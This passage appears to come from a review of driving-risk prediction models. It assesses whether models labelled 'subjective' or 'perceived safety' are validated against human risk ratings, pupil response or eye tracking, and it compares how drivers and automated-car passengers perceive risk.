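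Liao and colleagues report that the model improved on existing benchmarks for long-term prediction by 12.0 per cent on NGSIM, 28.2 per cent on highD and 20.8 per cent on MoCAD, another driving dataset. These gains in position accuracy support the claim that the complete model predicts behaviour, but they do not show that a driver with a "cautious" profile felt more danger than one with a "bold" profile. A driver may also keep a long gap because the traffic allows it or the car is heavily loaded.

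In *Beyond vision*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) predict perceived risk directly. Their Transformer takes in images of the traffic scene, written descriptions, traffic and environmental data, and the driver's demographic details, and applies attention within and between these kinds of data. The images can include conditions that a risk field usually leaves out, such as poor visibility, and the demographic details allow the model to make different predictions for two people viewing the same scene. Liu, Li and colleagues report better predictions than existing models. But two people of the same age, gender and experience can still disagree about risk, and a model would need several ratings from each of them to learn how their perceptions differ.

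### Drivers and passengers

A driver chooses the speed and knows when the car is about to turn. A passenger in an automated car learns of each manoeuvre only when it begins, and may be unable to stop it. The same field value could therefore correspond to different levels of unease for the driver and the passenger.

The Nissan study comes closest to a direct comparison of driving and riding, because the same eight people did both on the same track. The DRF parameters came from manual driving and still matched the complaints about automated driving in bends, so at least some of what the field captures applies to both. Kolekar and colleagues recorded steering and speed when people drove, but comments and takeovers when they rode, so the study can't show whether the same manoeuvre feels more dangerous to a passenger. They had planned laps in which the car would replay a manual drive, but it could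 not reproduce the trajectories accurately.

The people who rode in the automated car were not typical passengers, because Nissan had certified them to operate it and they could take over whenever they wanted. The online participants in the large rating study had no controls and felt no braking. He, Li and colleagues note that occupants' fear may also depend on how much control they have and how well they understand the car's behaviour, but the researchers varied neither.

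PCAD could represent this difference through its imagined velocity for the ego vehicle, which represents imprecise control by a human or an automated system. An engineer could give it a larger value for passengers who distrust the car. The fitted values do not yet show such an effect. The standard deviation along the road was 0.80 m/s for the automated car in the merging data and 6.58 m/s for the manual drivers in the obstacle data, but the two experiments also differed in the hazards, the instructions and the element of surprise.

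### Whether the labels have been tested

Several models have psychological names that their tests do not support. Zuo and colleagues did not use ratings of danger to calibrate or test their "subjective field". Ning and colleagues reused the field and evaluated only the predicted paths. The evidence for "Perceived Safety" in the Cognitive-Informed Transformer likewise consists of position errors. In the title of the DRIFT paper, "human-like" refers to agreement with recorded lane changes.

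There is no better evidence that learned attention weights match what drivers perceive. Ning and colleagues did not compare RHP's weights for future moments with drivers' eye movements. Yang and colleagues trained their cross-attention network on ratings, which tests its output, but its internal weights could still differ from the order in which people look at things.

The large rating project is the only study in this section with bodily measurements, which came from the 25 people in the simulator. Over nine events, the peak of the inferred risk curve had a correlation of 0.47 with the peak pupil response and −0.35 with heart rate, but neither was statistically significant. The timing agreed better, as pupil size typically changed 0.4 seconds before the inferred risk did. These results concern the inferred curve, not a risk field, and pupil size does not show which vehicle a person is looking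 at.

Researchers could use the data published by He, Li and colleagues to test whether the "subjective" field predicts perceived risk. They could fit the field's scales to some of the 105 events, predict the ratings for the rest, and compare the results with those from PCAD and from a formula that uses only the gap to the nearest vehicle. If the field did no better than the gap formula, its extra parameters would not help predict perceived risk.

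Testing whether attention weights match what drivers perceive would require an eye tracker. The test could check whether drivers look more often at vehicles with higher weights than at others at the same distance and closing speed. Even a close match would leave some doubt, because drivers also look at an empty lane before moving into it and can notice a braking car without looking straight at it.
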